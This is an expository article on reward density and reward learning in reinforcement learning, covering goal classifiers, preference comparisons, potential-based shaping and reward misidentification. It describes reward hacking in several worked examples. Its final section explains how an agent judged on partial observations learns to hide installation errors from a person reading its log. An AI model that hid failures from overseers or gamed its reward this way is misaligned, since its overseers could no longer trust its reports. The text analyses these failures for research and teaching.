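A checker that grades only the last line of an answer gives a language model one number for a long series of choices. This reward is *sparse* because it is the same almost everywhere and changes only on success. A *dense* reward changes along the way, so it signals whether the agent is getting closer to success. Success examples and preferences tend to produce rewards of different density, and with most algorithms this difference can determine whether the agent learns a long task.

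### Ten right choices in a row

Suppose a task consists of ten choices between two actions. One action is right each time, and a wrong one sends the agent back to the start. After ten right choices in a row, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the task ends. An untrained agent chooses at random. Let $E_k$ be the average number of steps it needs for $k$ right choices in a row. It first needs $k-1$ in a row and then one more choice, which is wrong half the time and means starting again:

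$$E_k=E_{k-1}+1+\tfrac12E_k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad E_k=2E_{k-1}+2$$

Since $E_0=0$, the next values are 2, 6 and 14, and $E_{10}$ is 2,046. Each extra choice roughly doubles the wait, so a task with twenty choices would take about 2.1 million steps. Every reward is 0 until the first success, so until then the agent has no reason to prefer either action.

Suppose the agent now also receives a reward of 1 for every right choice, and that it repeats any choice that has earned a reward and guesses otherwise. If it guesses wrong, it goes back through the choices it already knows and guesses again. Finding the $k$-th right choice then takes $k+1$ steps on average, so finding all ten takes 65 steps and finding twenty takes 230. Real algorithms would take longer because they must receive a reward many times before they reliably repeat the choice that earned it, but the time would no longer double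 with each added choice.

Robot tasks can be far harder than the ten-choice task. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) let a simulated robot arm move at random on three tasks: putting a block in a bin, a lid on a box and a peg in a hole. The arm made 600,000 attempts at each task, or 75 million steps, and never succeeded.

### How a goal classifier becomes dense

The objective behind a set of success examples is sparse, with a reward of 1 in the success states and 0 everywhere else. A perfect goal classifier would reproduce this reward exactly, so if the task were to put a mug on a coaster, a mug one centimetre off the coaster would get the same score as one at the far end of the table. A real classifier can still provide a dense reward because it is imperfect. Neural networks often give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the mug near the coaster may score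 higher than the one far away.

To test whether this helps, Fu and colleagues also trained agents on the true sparse reward, which was 1 inside a region around the goal and 0 outside it. The table compares these agents' final distances from the goal with the VICE results given earlier.

| Task | VICE | True sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.64 (0.32) and 0.62 (0.55) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Pusher | 0.09 (0.01) and 0.11 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |
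| Maze | 0.20 (0.19) and 0.23 (0.15) | 0.11 (0.01) |

VICE did better than the sparse reward on the ant and pusher tasks. The pusher result is more convincing, because the ant's results with the sparse reward varied so much between trials. On the pusher task, VICE also did about as well as a hand-written dense reward, which a robot with only a camera couldn't have calculated because it used the exact positions of the arm and the object.

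In the maze, the sparse reward worked better. This is probably because the agent often reached the goal by accident, since Fu and colleagues describe the ant and pusher tasks as more difficult. Once an agent has enough successes to learn from, an exact reward is better than an estimated one.

A classifier doesn't always provide a smooth slope towards the goal. Singh and colleagues point out that a small change in an image can drastically change a network's output, and that a classifier with a sharp boundary between success and failure is much like a sparse reward. They smoothed theirs with *mixup*, which trains the classifier on blends of two images $s_i$ and $s_j$ and of their labels:

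$$\tilde s=\lambda s_i+(1-\lambda)s_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

The program draws $\lambda$ at random between 0 and 1. If it blends 70% of a success photograph with 30% of a failure photograph, the label is 0.7, so the classifier learns to change its output gradually from one kind of image to the other. In simulation, mixup greatly helped the robot open a door and pick up a ball, but slightly hurt its performance at pushing a mug.

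Mixup smooths the classifier's score between images, but the classifier can't learn from it which states lie between the start and the goal. An equal blend of a success image and a failure image shows two faint mugs, one on the coaster and one off it, while an image of a mug halfway to the coaster shows one solid mug between those positions.

### When looking closer isn't being closer

*MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) shows how both sharp and smooth classifiers can fail. The agent had to zigzag through a maze from the top left corner to the bottom right. A fully trained classifier can give almost 0 to every place the agent has visited, so the agent has no signal about which way to go. A smoothed classifier gives high scores to places near the goal on the map, including places on the wrong side of the last wall. According to the developers' account in Robohub, *Making RL tractable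 by learning more informative reward functions* (2021), the agent gets stuck there and never explores beyond the wall.

The same problem can arise whenever the route to the goal leads away from a state that resembles the goal. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In the shortest solution for three discs, the first move puts the smallest disc on the target peg and the third move takes it off again. A reward for resembling the finished stack would fall on that third move.

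Li and colleagues' remedy is a classifier whose score reflects how much evidence it has about a state. To score a state $s$, the program in principle trains the classifier twice, once with $s$ added to the data as a success and once with $s$ added as a failure. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_0$ are the weights of the two resulting networks, the reward is

$$r(s)=\frac{p_{\theta_1}(\text{success}\mid s)}{p_{\theta_1}(\text{success}\mid s)+p_{\theta_0}(\text{failure}\mid s)}$$

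If the agent has never seen anything like $s$, each network can easily fit the label it received, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the reward is about 0.5. If the agent has visited $s$ a hundred times, the data already contain a hundred failure labels for it. Adding one success label hardly changes the first network's output, so the reward stays close to 0.

When the classifier learns about each state separately, the formula reduces to counting. If $s$ appears $G$ times among the success examples and the agent has visited it $N$ times, the reward is

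$$\frac{G+1}{N+G+2}$$

A state that isn't among the examples gets a reward of $1/(N+2)$ after $N$ visits, which is 0.5 before the first visit, 0.33 after one visit and 0.01 after 98. In the maze, the reward for the place behind the last wall therefore falls as the agent keeps visiting it.

A reward based only on visit counts would make the agent search everywhere. With a neural network, what the classifier learns about one state also affects its scores for similar ones, so an unvisited state scores higher if it resembles the success examples. In a task where a robot arm had to raise a ball, the reward rose smoothly as the ball neared its position in the success examples. Li and colleagues report that the agent had visited only about 70% of the possible states by the end of training.

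Training two networks for every state would take over a month per agent, according to Robohub. MURAL instead uses meta-learning to prepare one network that can adapt to an added label in a single training step, which makes the scores about 400 times faster to calculate.

Li and colleagues tested MURAL on seven simulated tasks, including mazes, robot-arm tasks and moving an object to a new position with a robot hand. It learned more efficiently than VICE and also outperformed a version of VICE with a separate bonus for visiting new states, so exploration alone doesn't explain its advantage. It matched or outperformed a reward based on straight-line distance to the goal. However, the classifier mostly received the simulator's full description of the state. With camera images, a change in lighting could make a familiar position look new.

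### Why preferences usually give a dense reward

A person can choose between two clips even when neither shows a success. In Enduro, an untrained agent driving at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from. A rater can still prefer the clip in which the agent is catching up with the car ahead. Christiano and colleagues got better results in Enduro from human comparisons than from the real score.

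The instructions given to raters partly explain the good results with human answers on the Ant task. Raters had to choose the clip in which the robot stood upright. If it didn't stand upright in either clip, they chose the one in which its centre was higher, and they used speed only to break ties. The simulator's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. Somebody still had to realise that a robot should stand before it runs, just as they would when writing a reward by hand, but they could tell raters this in a sentence without deciding how many points standing was worth.

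Preferences can also make a reward denser when a program gives the answers. Suppose a three-step clip of the ten-choice task shows the last three choices and the final reward. The program ranks it above any clip without the final reward, so training raises the predicted reward for all three choices, including the two that earned nothing. On the robot tasks, 1,400 synthetic answers gave slightly better results than the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be because the learned reward was positive for behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

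A program that judges by a sparse reward calls a tie whenever both clips earn nothing. If an agent chooses at random in the ten-choice task and the clips are 25 steps long, as in the Atari experiments, about 98% of pairs are ties. A person who could see how many right choices the agent had made would often prefer one clip. In the Atari games with sparse scores, ties were fairly common but never a large majority, because a clip is more likely than a single frame to contain a reward. Some ties are useful, since each one pushes the predicted totals for the two clips closer together, but if nearly every answer is a tie, the model learns a nearly constant reward.

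### Does the extra reward change the best policy?

Adding reward to speed up learning is called *shaping*, and it can change which policy is best. In the ten-choice task, a bonus of 1 for each right choice makes the right choices easy to find. An agent that finishes collects ten bonuses and the final reward, for a return of about 10.5 with $\gamma=0.99$. But an agent that makes nine right choices and then a deliberate mistake returns to the start, where it can collect the nine bonuses again. Repeating this forever gives a return of about 90, so the best policy is never to finish.

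Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe two similar cases. If an agent that should ride a bicycle to a destination gets an extra reward for keeping its balance, it may just ride in circles. If a robot footballer gets an extra reward for getting the ball, it may earn more reward from touching the ball than from scoring goals.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, called a *potential*, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$:

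$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The agent earns reward for moving to a higher potential and has to pay it back when it moves down again. Over a whole run, all the terms except the first cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0)$$

This holds as long as the potential is bounded and is 0 wherever the task ends. The total added reward depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't change, so the best policy remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can change the best policy in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that this remains true even when the designer knows some things about how the environment works.

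For the ten-choice task, a suitable potential is minus the number of right choices still needed. A right choice then adds between 1 and 1.09 to the reward, and a mistake after nine right choices subtracts 8.9. The added reward over the whole run totals exactly 10 for every policy, whether it finishes or keeps going back to the start. Policies therefore differ only in the final reward, so finishing is best again.

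Wiewiora (2003) proved that an agent trained with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an agent trained without it whose initial value estimates are based on the potential. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, while a bad one can slow it down without changing what the agent should eventually learn.

The usual reward from a goal classifier, $\log p(\text{success}\mid s)$, fails this test because it rewards the agent for being in a high-scoring state, whether or not it has made progress. Suppose the place behind the maze's last wall scores 0.5, the goal scores 0.99, and the way around the wall takes 60 steps through places that score 0.01. Staying behind the wall forever gives a return of about −69, while walking to the goal and staying there gives about −209. Staying behind the wall is therefore the better policy under this reward, and more exploration won't help unless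 the scores change. In VICE and MURAL, the scores change because the states the agent visits become new negative examples.

A designer could instead use the classifier's score as a potential and add the resulting reward to a sparse signal for success. Even a misleading score would then leave the best policy unchanged, but the success signal would have to come from another source, such as a person or a stricter classifier.

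A reward that fails the test can still work. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study with a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used direct shaping without this guarantee.

Rewards learned from preferences have no guarantee either. If raters favour an upright Ant, the reward model may reward every timestep the Ant is upright, even if it stands still. This is probably less of a problem in Enduro. Raters who prefer a car that is catching up will presumably reject one that is falling back, so the agent can't gain much by alternating between the two.

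### If people judge the choices

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people pay more attention to how good the choices were. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the robot reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, but in the second the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them, so it will reach the goal four steps later. Its *regret*, the return it has lost through bad choices, is 4 in the second clip and 0 in the first. In earlier work, Knox's group found that regret predicts people's preferences better than total reward does.

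The regret of a single choice is minus its *optimal advantage*, which compares the action with the best one available:

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest average return the agent can get after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V^*(s)$ is the highest it can get from $s$. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for every worse action. If people judge by regret, a reward model trained in the usual way learns an approximation of this advantage, although its developers think it has learned the reward.

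Mistaking the advantage for a reward can be helpful. If every step of the ten-choice task gives a reward of $-1$, each right choice has an advantage of 0, and a wrong choice after $k$ right ones has an advantage of $-(k+1)$. An agent that receives these numbers as rewards can judge each choice immediately, without learning what happens later. The exact advantage also passes Ng and colleagues' test, because using $V^*$ as the potential turns the true reward into the advantage. In small grid worlds, a standard algorithm learned faster from a fitted advantage than from the true reward, though a program generated the preferences using the regret rule.

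But a fitted advantage has errors. Comparisons between equally long clips can't determine a constant added to the reward at every step. The constant doesn't matter if every run has the same length, as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, but it does if the agent's behaviour affects when a run ends.

Suppose again that every step has a reward of −1 until the robot reaches its goal. A step forward then has an advantage of 0, and a step back has an advantage of −2. If the fitted advantages are all too high by 1.1, the robot gets a reward of 1.1 for a step forward and −0.9 for a step back. It gains 0.2 each time it goes forward and back, so it can collect more reward by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. If the fitted advantages are all too low, every step has a negative reward, and the agent will end the run as soon as possible, even in a task that it should keep doing.

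In 1,080 runs, Knox and colleagues compared using the fitted function as a reward for reinforcement learning to choosing the action with the highest fitted advantage in each state. The results differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the best loop's total reward correctly predicted which use would do better. Including steps after the end of the task in the clips brought the best action's value closer to 0, its correct value, but didn't remove the error completely. If people do judge by regret, choosing the highest advantage is simpler and safer, and it needs no further reinforcement learning.

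### Rewards for progress

Some recent robot systems, including Robometer and the value network in π\*0.6, learn a dense measure of progress directly. The value network needs only one success-or-failure label per attempt, so people can get a dense signal from sparse labels if the robot has recorded enough attempts.

Progress models learn from the order of events, which gives them an advantage over a goal classifier. If every expert recording of the Tower of Hanoi shows the small disc leaving the target peg in the third move, a progress model can learn to count that move as a step forward. However, its estimates may be unreliable in states that no recording shows, so an agent could exploit them much as it exploits a classifier.

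If the reward at each step is the current level of progress, an agent can collect a lot of reward by staying at 90%. If the reward is instead the change in progress, gains and losses cancel, much as they do with a potential. π\*0.6 judges actions by such changes, so its robots gain nothing by staying at the same level of progress.

### Reaching a goal without any reward

The arm that failed 600,000 times by moving at random did learn all three tasks, and it didn't need a dense reward. Liu and colleagues gave it a single goal state, such as the block in the bin, and no reward of any kind. Their method, *contrastive reinforcement learning*, trains two networks, $\phi$ and $\psi$, each of which outputs a list of numbers. The program takes a state and action from the agent's experience along with a state that came some steps later. It trains the networks to make the product $\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s_f)$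 high when $s_f$ really did follow $s$ and $a$, and low when $s_f$ comes from elsewhere in the data. For a goal $g$, the trained product approximates

$$\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(g)=\log p(g\mid s,a)-\log p(g)$$

The method estimates how much more likely the agent is to reach the goal after a given action than in general. The policy learns to choose actions for which this estimate is high, and the agent always practises with the same difficult goal.

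Liu and colleagues had expected this to work badly, because an agent that has never reached the goal has no data about how to get there. On average, the agent first succeeded after 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block and 15,895 with the peg. Long before that, it had learned to move its gripper, then to push the object and finally to pick it up. It did clearly better than a standard algorithm with dense, hand-written rewards, and better than a version that practised with easier goals chosen by people.

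Liu and colleagues couldn't explain why the method explored so well. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, found that the agent does have a dense reward, but one that it creates for itself. They proved, under an assumption about how the two networks line up after training, that the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\psi(s_t)^\top\psi(g)\Big]$$

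In effect, the agent gets a reward in every state that resembles the goal, as measured by $\psi$. At first $\psi$ hardly distinguishes between states, so they all resemble the goal. Training then makes the states visited in failed attempts resemble the goal less, and the agent tries others. After a success, the states along that route come to resemble the goal more, and the agent follows it again. A simplified version of the method without neural networks explored in the same way, so the effect doesn't depend on them. MURAL also makes states from failed attempts less attractive, but it has to retrain a classifier to do so.

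Later results also support this. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, improved contrastive learning's performance on simulated tasks by a factor of 2 to 50 using much deeper networks, with up to 1,024 layers. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) applied contrastive learning to teams of agents with a shared goal. In four environments, it was the only method tested that earned any reward. In *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026), a contrastive version of the widely used algorithm PPO, trained without rewards, matched or outperformed ordinary PPO trained with rewards on 12 of 18 tasks.

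These results weaken the case for dense rewards from people when the task is to reach a known state. They are much less relevant when many end states would do, such as a book in any free slot, because the agent aims for one particular state. The agent also needs a lot of practice. At 125 steps per attempt, Liu and colleagues' arm took between about 400,000 and 2 million steps to succeed for the first time, while Singh and colleagues' real robot finished learning different tasks in 6,200 to 25,000 steps. A backflip has no goal state to give the agent, so a person's judgement of which attempt came closer is still a practical source of dense reward.

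## Which wrong rewards fit the data equally well?

A learned reward can be dense and agree with everything the person supplied, yet still reward the wrong behaviour, because the same photographs or comparisons usually fit many different rewards. Some of this ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. The rest arises because the data cover only part of what the agent can do, or because the person misjudged the scene.

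### Photographs leave out the failed attempts

A person who collects success examples discards everything else. Suppose someone puts objects away on two shelves, and an attempt succeeds if the object stays on the shelf. They try the high shelf 90 times and succeed 45 times, then try the low shelf 10 times and succeed 9 times. The agent receives a photograph of each success, 45 of the high shelf and 9 of the low one. The high shelf appears five times as often, although attempts there succeed only 50% of the time, compared with 90% for the low shelf.

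Eysenbach and colleagues describe this problem with Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{success}\mid s)=\frac{p(s\mid\text{success})\;p(\text{success})}{p(s)}$$

Here $p(s)$ is how often the person was in state $s$, whether or not they succeeded. For the high shelf, the formula gives $0.83\times0.54/0.9=0.5$, and for the low shelf $0.17\times0.54/0.1=0.9$. The agent can estimate $p(s\mid\text{success})$ by counting photographs, but it cannot find $p(s)$. Someone who tried each shelf 50 times could have produced the same photographs with success rates of 90% on the high shelf and 18% on the low one.

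If every photograph shows a definite success, such as a mug standing on a coaster, the true probability of success is 1 for all of them. But a goal classifier's output depends on how common a state is among the examples relative to the negatives, so the person's habits still affect the reward.

One solution is to assume that the person visited each state as often as it occurs in the agent's own data. Eysenbach and colleagues' main method does this, and they point out that VICE and Singh's method need the same assumption but don't state it. The assumption implies that the person and the robot have the same abilities. But a person may mostly use a high shelf, at eye level, while a robot mostly reaches a lower one. If 30% of the robot's data show the high shelf and 70% the low one, the robot will estimate that the high shelf is almost twelve times as successful. It will then prefer the shelf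 it finds harder to reach, which in this example is also less reliable. The assumption doesn't have to hold exactly, though, since recursive classification also worked in experiments that violated it.

The other solution is to plan for the worst case, which means choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable $p(s)$:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{p(s)}\;\sum_s p^\pi(s)\,\frac{p(s\mid\text{success})\;p(\text{success})}{p(s)}$$

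The term $p^\pi(s)$ is the share of time the agent spends in state $s$, with later moments counting for less. Suppose the agent knows that the person made 100 attempts but not how many were at each shelf. If the agent always uses the low shelf, then in the worst case the person made 55 attempts there, because at least 45 must have been at the high shelf, and the success rate is 9 out of 55, or 16%. If it always uses the high shelf, the worst case is 45 out of 91, or 49%. If it uses the high shelf five times out of six, as in the photographs, its success rate is at least 54%. No policy can guarantee more, because the person may have divided their attempts in the same proportion, in which case attempts at either shelf would succeed 54% of the time.

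Eysenbach and colleagues prove that planning for the worst case is equivalent to minimising the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$H^2=\sum_s\Big(\sqrt{p^\pi(s)}-\sqrt{p(s\mid\text{success})}\Big)^2$$

This distance is zero when the agent visits the example states in the same proportions as the examples do. The cautious agent therefore copies the person's habits, which here means using the worse shelf most of the time. That is reasonable if nobody knows how the examples came about. If the person remembers roughly how many attempts they made at each shelf, the agent can use the formula directly and choose the low shelf.

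### A constant that comparisons can't reveal

Preferences between clips of equal length don't show whether a constant has been added to the reward. Adding $c$ to the reward at every step raises the total for each $k$-step clip by $kc$, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts the same preference probabilities.

Suppose the reward model gives Hopper 0.3 per step for hopping well and −0.3 for hopping clumsily. Adding 0.5 to every step gives 0.8 and 0.2, and subtracting 0.5 gives −0.2 and −0.8. All three versions fit the comparisons equally well. But if the episode ends when Hopper falls over, the three versions lead to different behaviour. With $\gamma=0.99$, hopping well forever gives a return of 30 under the original reward, 80 with the added constant and −20 with the subtracted one. Falling over immediately gives a return close to 0, so with the subtracted constant the best policy is to fall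 over.

Normalising the rewards to a mean of zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, picks one of the possible constants, but not necessarily a safe one. An agent that performs below average would get negative rewards, so it would benefit from ending the episode.

Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing episodes of variable length. When a robot fell, they applied a penalty instead of ending the episode, and the agent had to learn about the penalty from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they didn't tell the agent when it lost a life or when a game ended, so successive games formed one continuous episode. The program that supplied synthetic answers treated the end of a game as a penalty in every game except Pong.

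The stated reason for removing early episode endings was that they reveal information about the task. If every step earns a positive reward and a fall ends the episode, the simulated robot Hopper will learn to stay upright even if the reward model has learned nothing about falling. The results would then have overstated how much the agent learned from people.

### Rewards that are always negative

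With a goal classifier, the designer's choice of formula sets the constant added to the reward at each step, often without the designer noticing. The usual reward, $\log p(\text{success}\mid s)$, is never positive, so extra steps can only lower the agent's total reward. Suppose an episode ends when the robot either succeeds or triggers a safety stop, and the classifier gives every state before success a probability of 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching the goal in 50 steps gives a total reward of about −182, while triggering the safety stop on the first step gives −4.6, so the best policy is to trigger the stop immediately.

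Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied this bias in adversarial imitation learning, which trains a discriminator $D$ on demonstrations much as VICE trains one on success examples. Three formulas for the reward are common:

| Reward | Sign | Effect if the agent can end the episode |
|---|---|---|
| $\log D$ | never positive | favours ending early |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | never negative | favours carrying on |
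| $\log D-\log(1-D)$, as in VICE | either | favours ending early at the start of training, when the discriminator easily recognises the agent's behaviour |

Their example of the second formula has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator outputs 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. These outputs give rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With $\gamma=0.99$, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the detour has a return of 2.44, so the agent does better by taking the detour.

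This bias can also make an algorithm look better than it is. For *DERAIL*, a set of small diagnostic tasks, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two environments in which the agent can either keep moving between two states or end the episode. Every step is worth +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. They tested three implementations of GAIL, an adversarial imitation algorithm. Two matched the expert when steps were worth +1 but did worse than random behaviour when steps were worth −1. The third succeeded when steps were worth −1 and failed when they were worth +1. Each implementation had a built-in tendency that was right in only one environment, even though the demonstrations showed the right behaviour in both.

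Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to treat the end of an episode as a state where the agent stays forever, and to learn a reward for that state too. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) objects that this doesn't distinguish between different endings, so reaching the goal and failing can earn the same final reward. A simpler remedy for a goal classifier is to run every episode for a fixed number of steps and keep scoring the state in which the robot stopped. The robot then receives about −0.01 per step if the mug is on the coaster, and −4.6 per step if it has triggered its safety stop.

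### What unlimited data would settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general account of this ambiguity. For each kind of data, the paper examines which rewards would remain possible if the agent had an unlimited amount of it, and whether the differences between those rewards matter for the intended use. The ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining rewards have the same best policies and the designer needs only a good policy.

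The table gives their results for comparisons, together with the two cases discussed above. "Bradley–Terry errors" means that people sometimes choose the worse clip, exactly as often as the formula predicts.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains unknown | Can it change the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of any length, with Bradley–Terry errors | rewards for steps that can't happen | no |
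| Complete runs, with Bradley–Terry errors | rewards for steps the agent can't reach, and potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state | no |
| Clips of any length, without errors | the scale of the reward and, in some environments, nearly everything except the order | yes, if outcomes depend on chance |
| Clips of one fixed length, with Bradley–Terry errors | at least a constant per step | yes, if the agent can end the episode |
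| Success examples | how often the person visited each state | yes |

Comparing clips of different lengths reveals the constant because it no longer cancels. If one clip is ten steps longer than the other, adding $c$ to every step changes the difference between their totals by $10c$. In theory, a few such comparisons would solve the problem of the falling Hopper. But people probably don't judge clips by their total reward. Asked to choose between ten steps of steady hopping and twenty, many would call it a tie. Skalse and colleagues' result also relies on comparisons between a single step and an empty clip, and they leave the effect of limits on clip length to future work.

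A person who makes mistakes can give the agent more information than one who doesn't. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10 under one reward and 0, 9 and 10 under another. A person who never makes mistakes ranks the outcomes the same way in both cases. But the difference matters if the agent has to choose between the middle outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. The chance is worth 5 on average, so the agent should take it under the first reward and choose the middle outcome under the second. Someone who makes Bradley–Terry errors would often prefer the middle outcome to the best one under the second reward, but hardly ever under the first, so the frequency of their mistakes shows how far apart the outcomes are. This works only if people's errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and Skalse and colleagues stress how heavily the result depends on that assumption.

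They also prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity when each kind settles something the other doesn't. Success examples and comparisons may complement each other in this way, since success examples can show which end states are successful and comparisons can show which of two successful end states is better.

### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

Real datasets leave out most of what an agent could do. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies reward models that predict preferences accurately but train bad policies. *Causal confusion* means a model relies on something that merely tends to accompany good behaviour in the data.

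They used three simulated tasks: reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They recorded an expert policy while replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. A program then compared every pair of recordings using the true reward. Datasets of 40, 120 and 324 recordings gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. They trained a reward model on each dataset, tested it on comparisons between new recordings, and trained policies on its rewards for a million steps.

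| Task | Comparisons | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 780 | 93.9% | 4% | 83% |
| | 7,140 | 96.2% | 5% | |
| | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10% | |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 6% | 99% |
| | 7,140 | 96.0% | 44% | |
| | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60% | |
| Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0% | 97% |
| | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% | |
| | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1% | |

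The failures came from maximising the wrong reward, not from poor reinforcement learning. With the largest datasets, the learned reward scored the bad policies higher than the good policies trained on the true reward. On the feeding task, for instance, it gave the bad policy 277 points and the good one 124.

The reaching arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. In the recordings, faster movement had slightly higher rewards, and the reward model extended this pattern to speeds far beyond any it had trained on. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. A reward for moving the spoon further back fitted the comparisons about as well as a reward for bringing it close to the mouth, because the two differ only behind the head and nearly all the recordings approached the mouth from the front.

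The largest dataset was less varied than its 52,326 comparisons suggest. They came from 324 recordings, all made by adding random actions to the same expert's behavior, so another thousand comparisons between those recordings would still have added almost no information about the area behind the patient's head. The test recordings were made the same way, so high accuracy on them did not reveal this gap.

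Tien and colleagues also looked at what made the problem worse:

- **Irrelevant measurements.** Removing joint speeds and other measurements that didn't affect the true reward greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading measurement was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the reward model needed.
- **Wrong answers.** When the simulated person made Bradley–Terry errors, fewer than 3% of the answers were wrong. The reward model still predicted new comparisons accurately, but the policies became much worse.
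- **Missing information.** If the reward model had no data about the food, the feeding policy succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when it did. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without any information about the food, so the reward model needed this information much more than the policy did.

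The robot still failed at scratching after Tien and colleagues had removed irrelevant measurements and wrong answers and supplied the missing information. A scratch depends on contact, movement and force together, and the network didn't learn this combination from the separate measurements. Performance rose sharply when they added a signal showing whether the robot had just scratched the itch. As with counting Hopper's rotations, the designer had to know what to add.

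On HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the two larger datasets produced roughly correct rewards, so this failure does not occur on every task. The comparisons also came from a program rather than a person. A person might notice the spinning arm and object to it, but only if a clip showed it, and none of the original recordings did. The 2026 method in which people give a reason with each choice addresses causal confusion more directly, because the reason can identify which part of the clip mattered.

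### Labels from the start of training only

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies, when all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. A program that knew the real score made the comparisons, so human error wasn't the cause. An obvious remedy is to have people compare examples of the agent's current behavior.

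Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong agent misses most balls and rarely scores, so early comparisons would mostly show that losing a point is bad. An agent that never loses a point would fully satisfy a reward based on those comparisons, even if it never scores. Later comparisons can include clips in which the agent scores, which show that scoring is better than an endless rally.

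Newer comparisons don't always help. Tien and colleagues repeated their experiment with 50 rounds of additional labels. In each round, they recorded ten runs of the latest policy and compared them with one another and with the earlier recordings. The policies still performed poorly, even though the reward model remained accurate on its test data.

Freire and colleagues point out that new clips may never correct a reward model that gives a good state too low a score. The agent learns to avoid that state, so it doesn't appear in later clips and its score stays low. The opposite error is easier to correct, because the agent goes to states that are scored too highly and people can mark them down. Freire and colleagues suspect the first kind of error is why Christiano's method did worse than learning from demonstrations on a task with ten choices in a row, where only one sequence earns any reward.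 Making the agent choose 10% of its actions at random while recording clips improved results on this task and made training more stable overall.

### What the evaluator can't see

The comparisons so far have been correct apart from occasional mistakes, but people can also make systematic errors when they see only part of the scene, like the evaluators who approved of a gripper that was merely in front of the object. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what an agent learns from such judgements.

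In their model, the agent knows the full state, while the person receives only an observation of it. The person forms a belief about what happened and compares clips by the return they expect under that belief. Let $O(\vec s)$ be what the person observes when the true sequence of states is $\vec s$, and let $B(\vec s'\mid O(\vec s))$ be the probability they then give to a sequence $\vec s'$. If $G$ is the true return, the reward model learns

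$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\sum_{\vec s'}B\big(\vec s'\mid O(\vec s)\big)\,G(\vec s')$$

apart from an added constant. The agent therefore maximises how good its behaviour looks to the person.

Their first example is a software agent that has to install two packages while a person reads the log. The agent can run the second installation in a way that hides error messages. Suppose the true reward is 0 for skipping this installation, −5 for a failure with a visible error and −6 for a failure with a hidden error. If the second package doesn't appear in the log, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. If they consider both equally likely, they value that log at −3, the average of 0 and −6. Hiding the error then makes a failure look 2 points better, although it is really 1 point worse. Hiding stops looking better only if the person thinks the chance of a hidden failure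 is at least five in six when the package is missing from the log.

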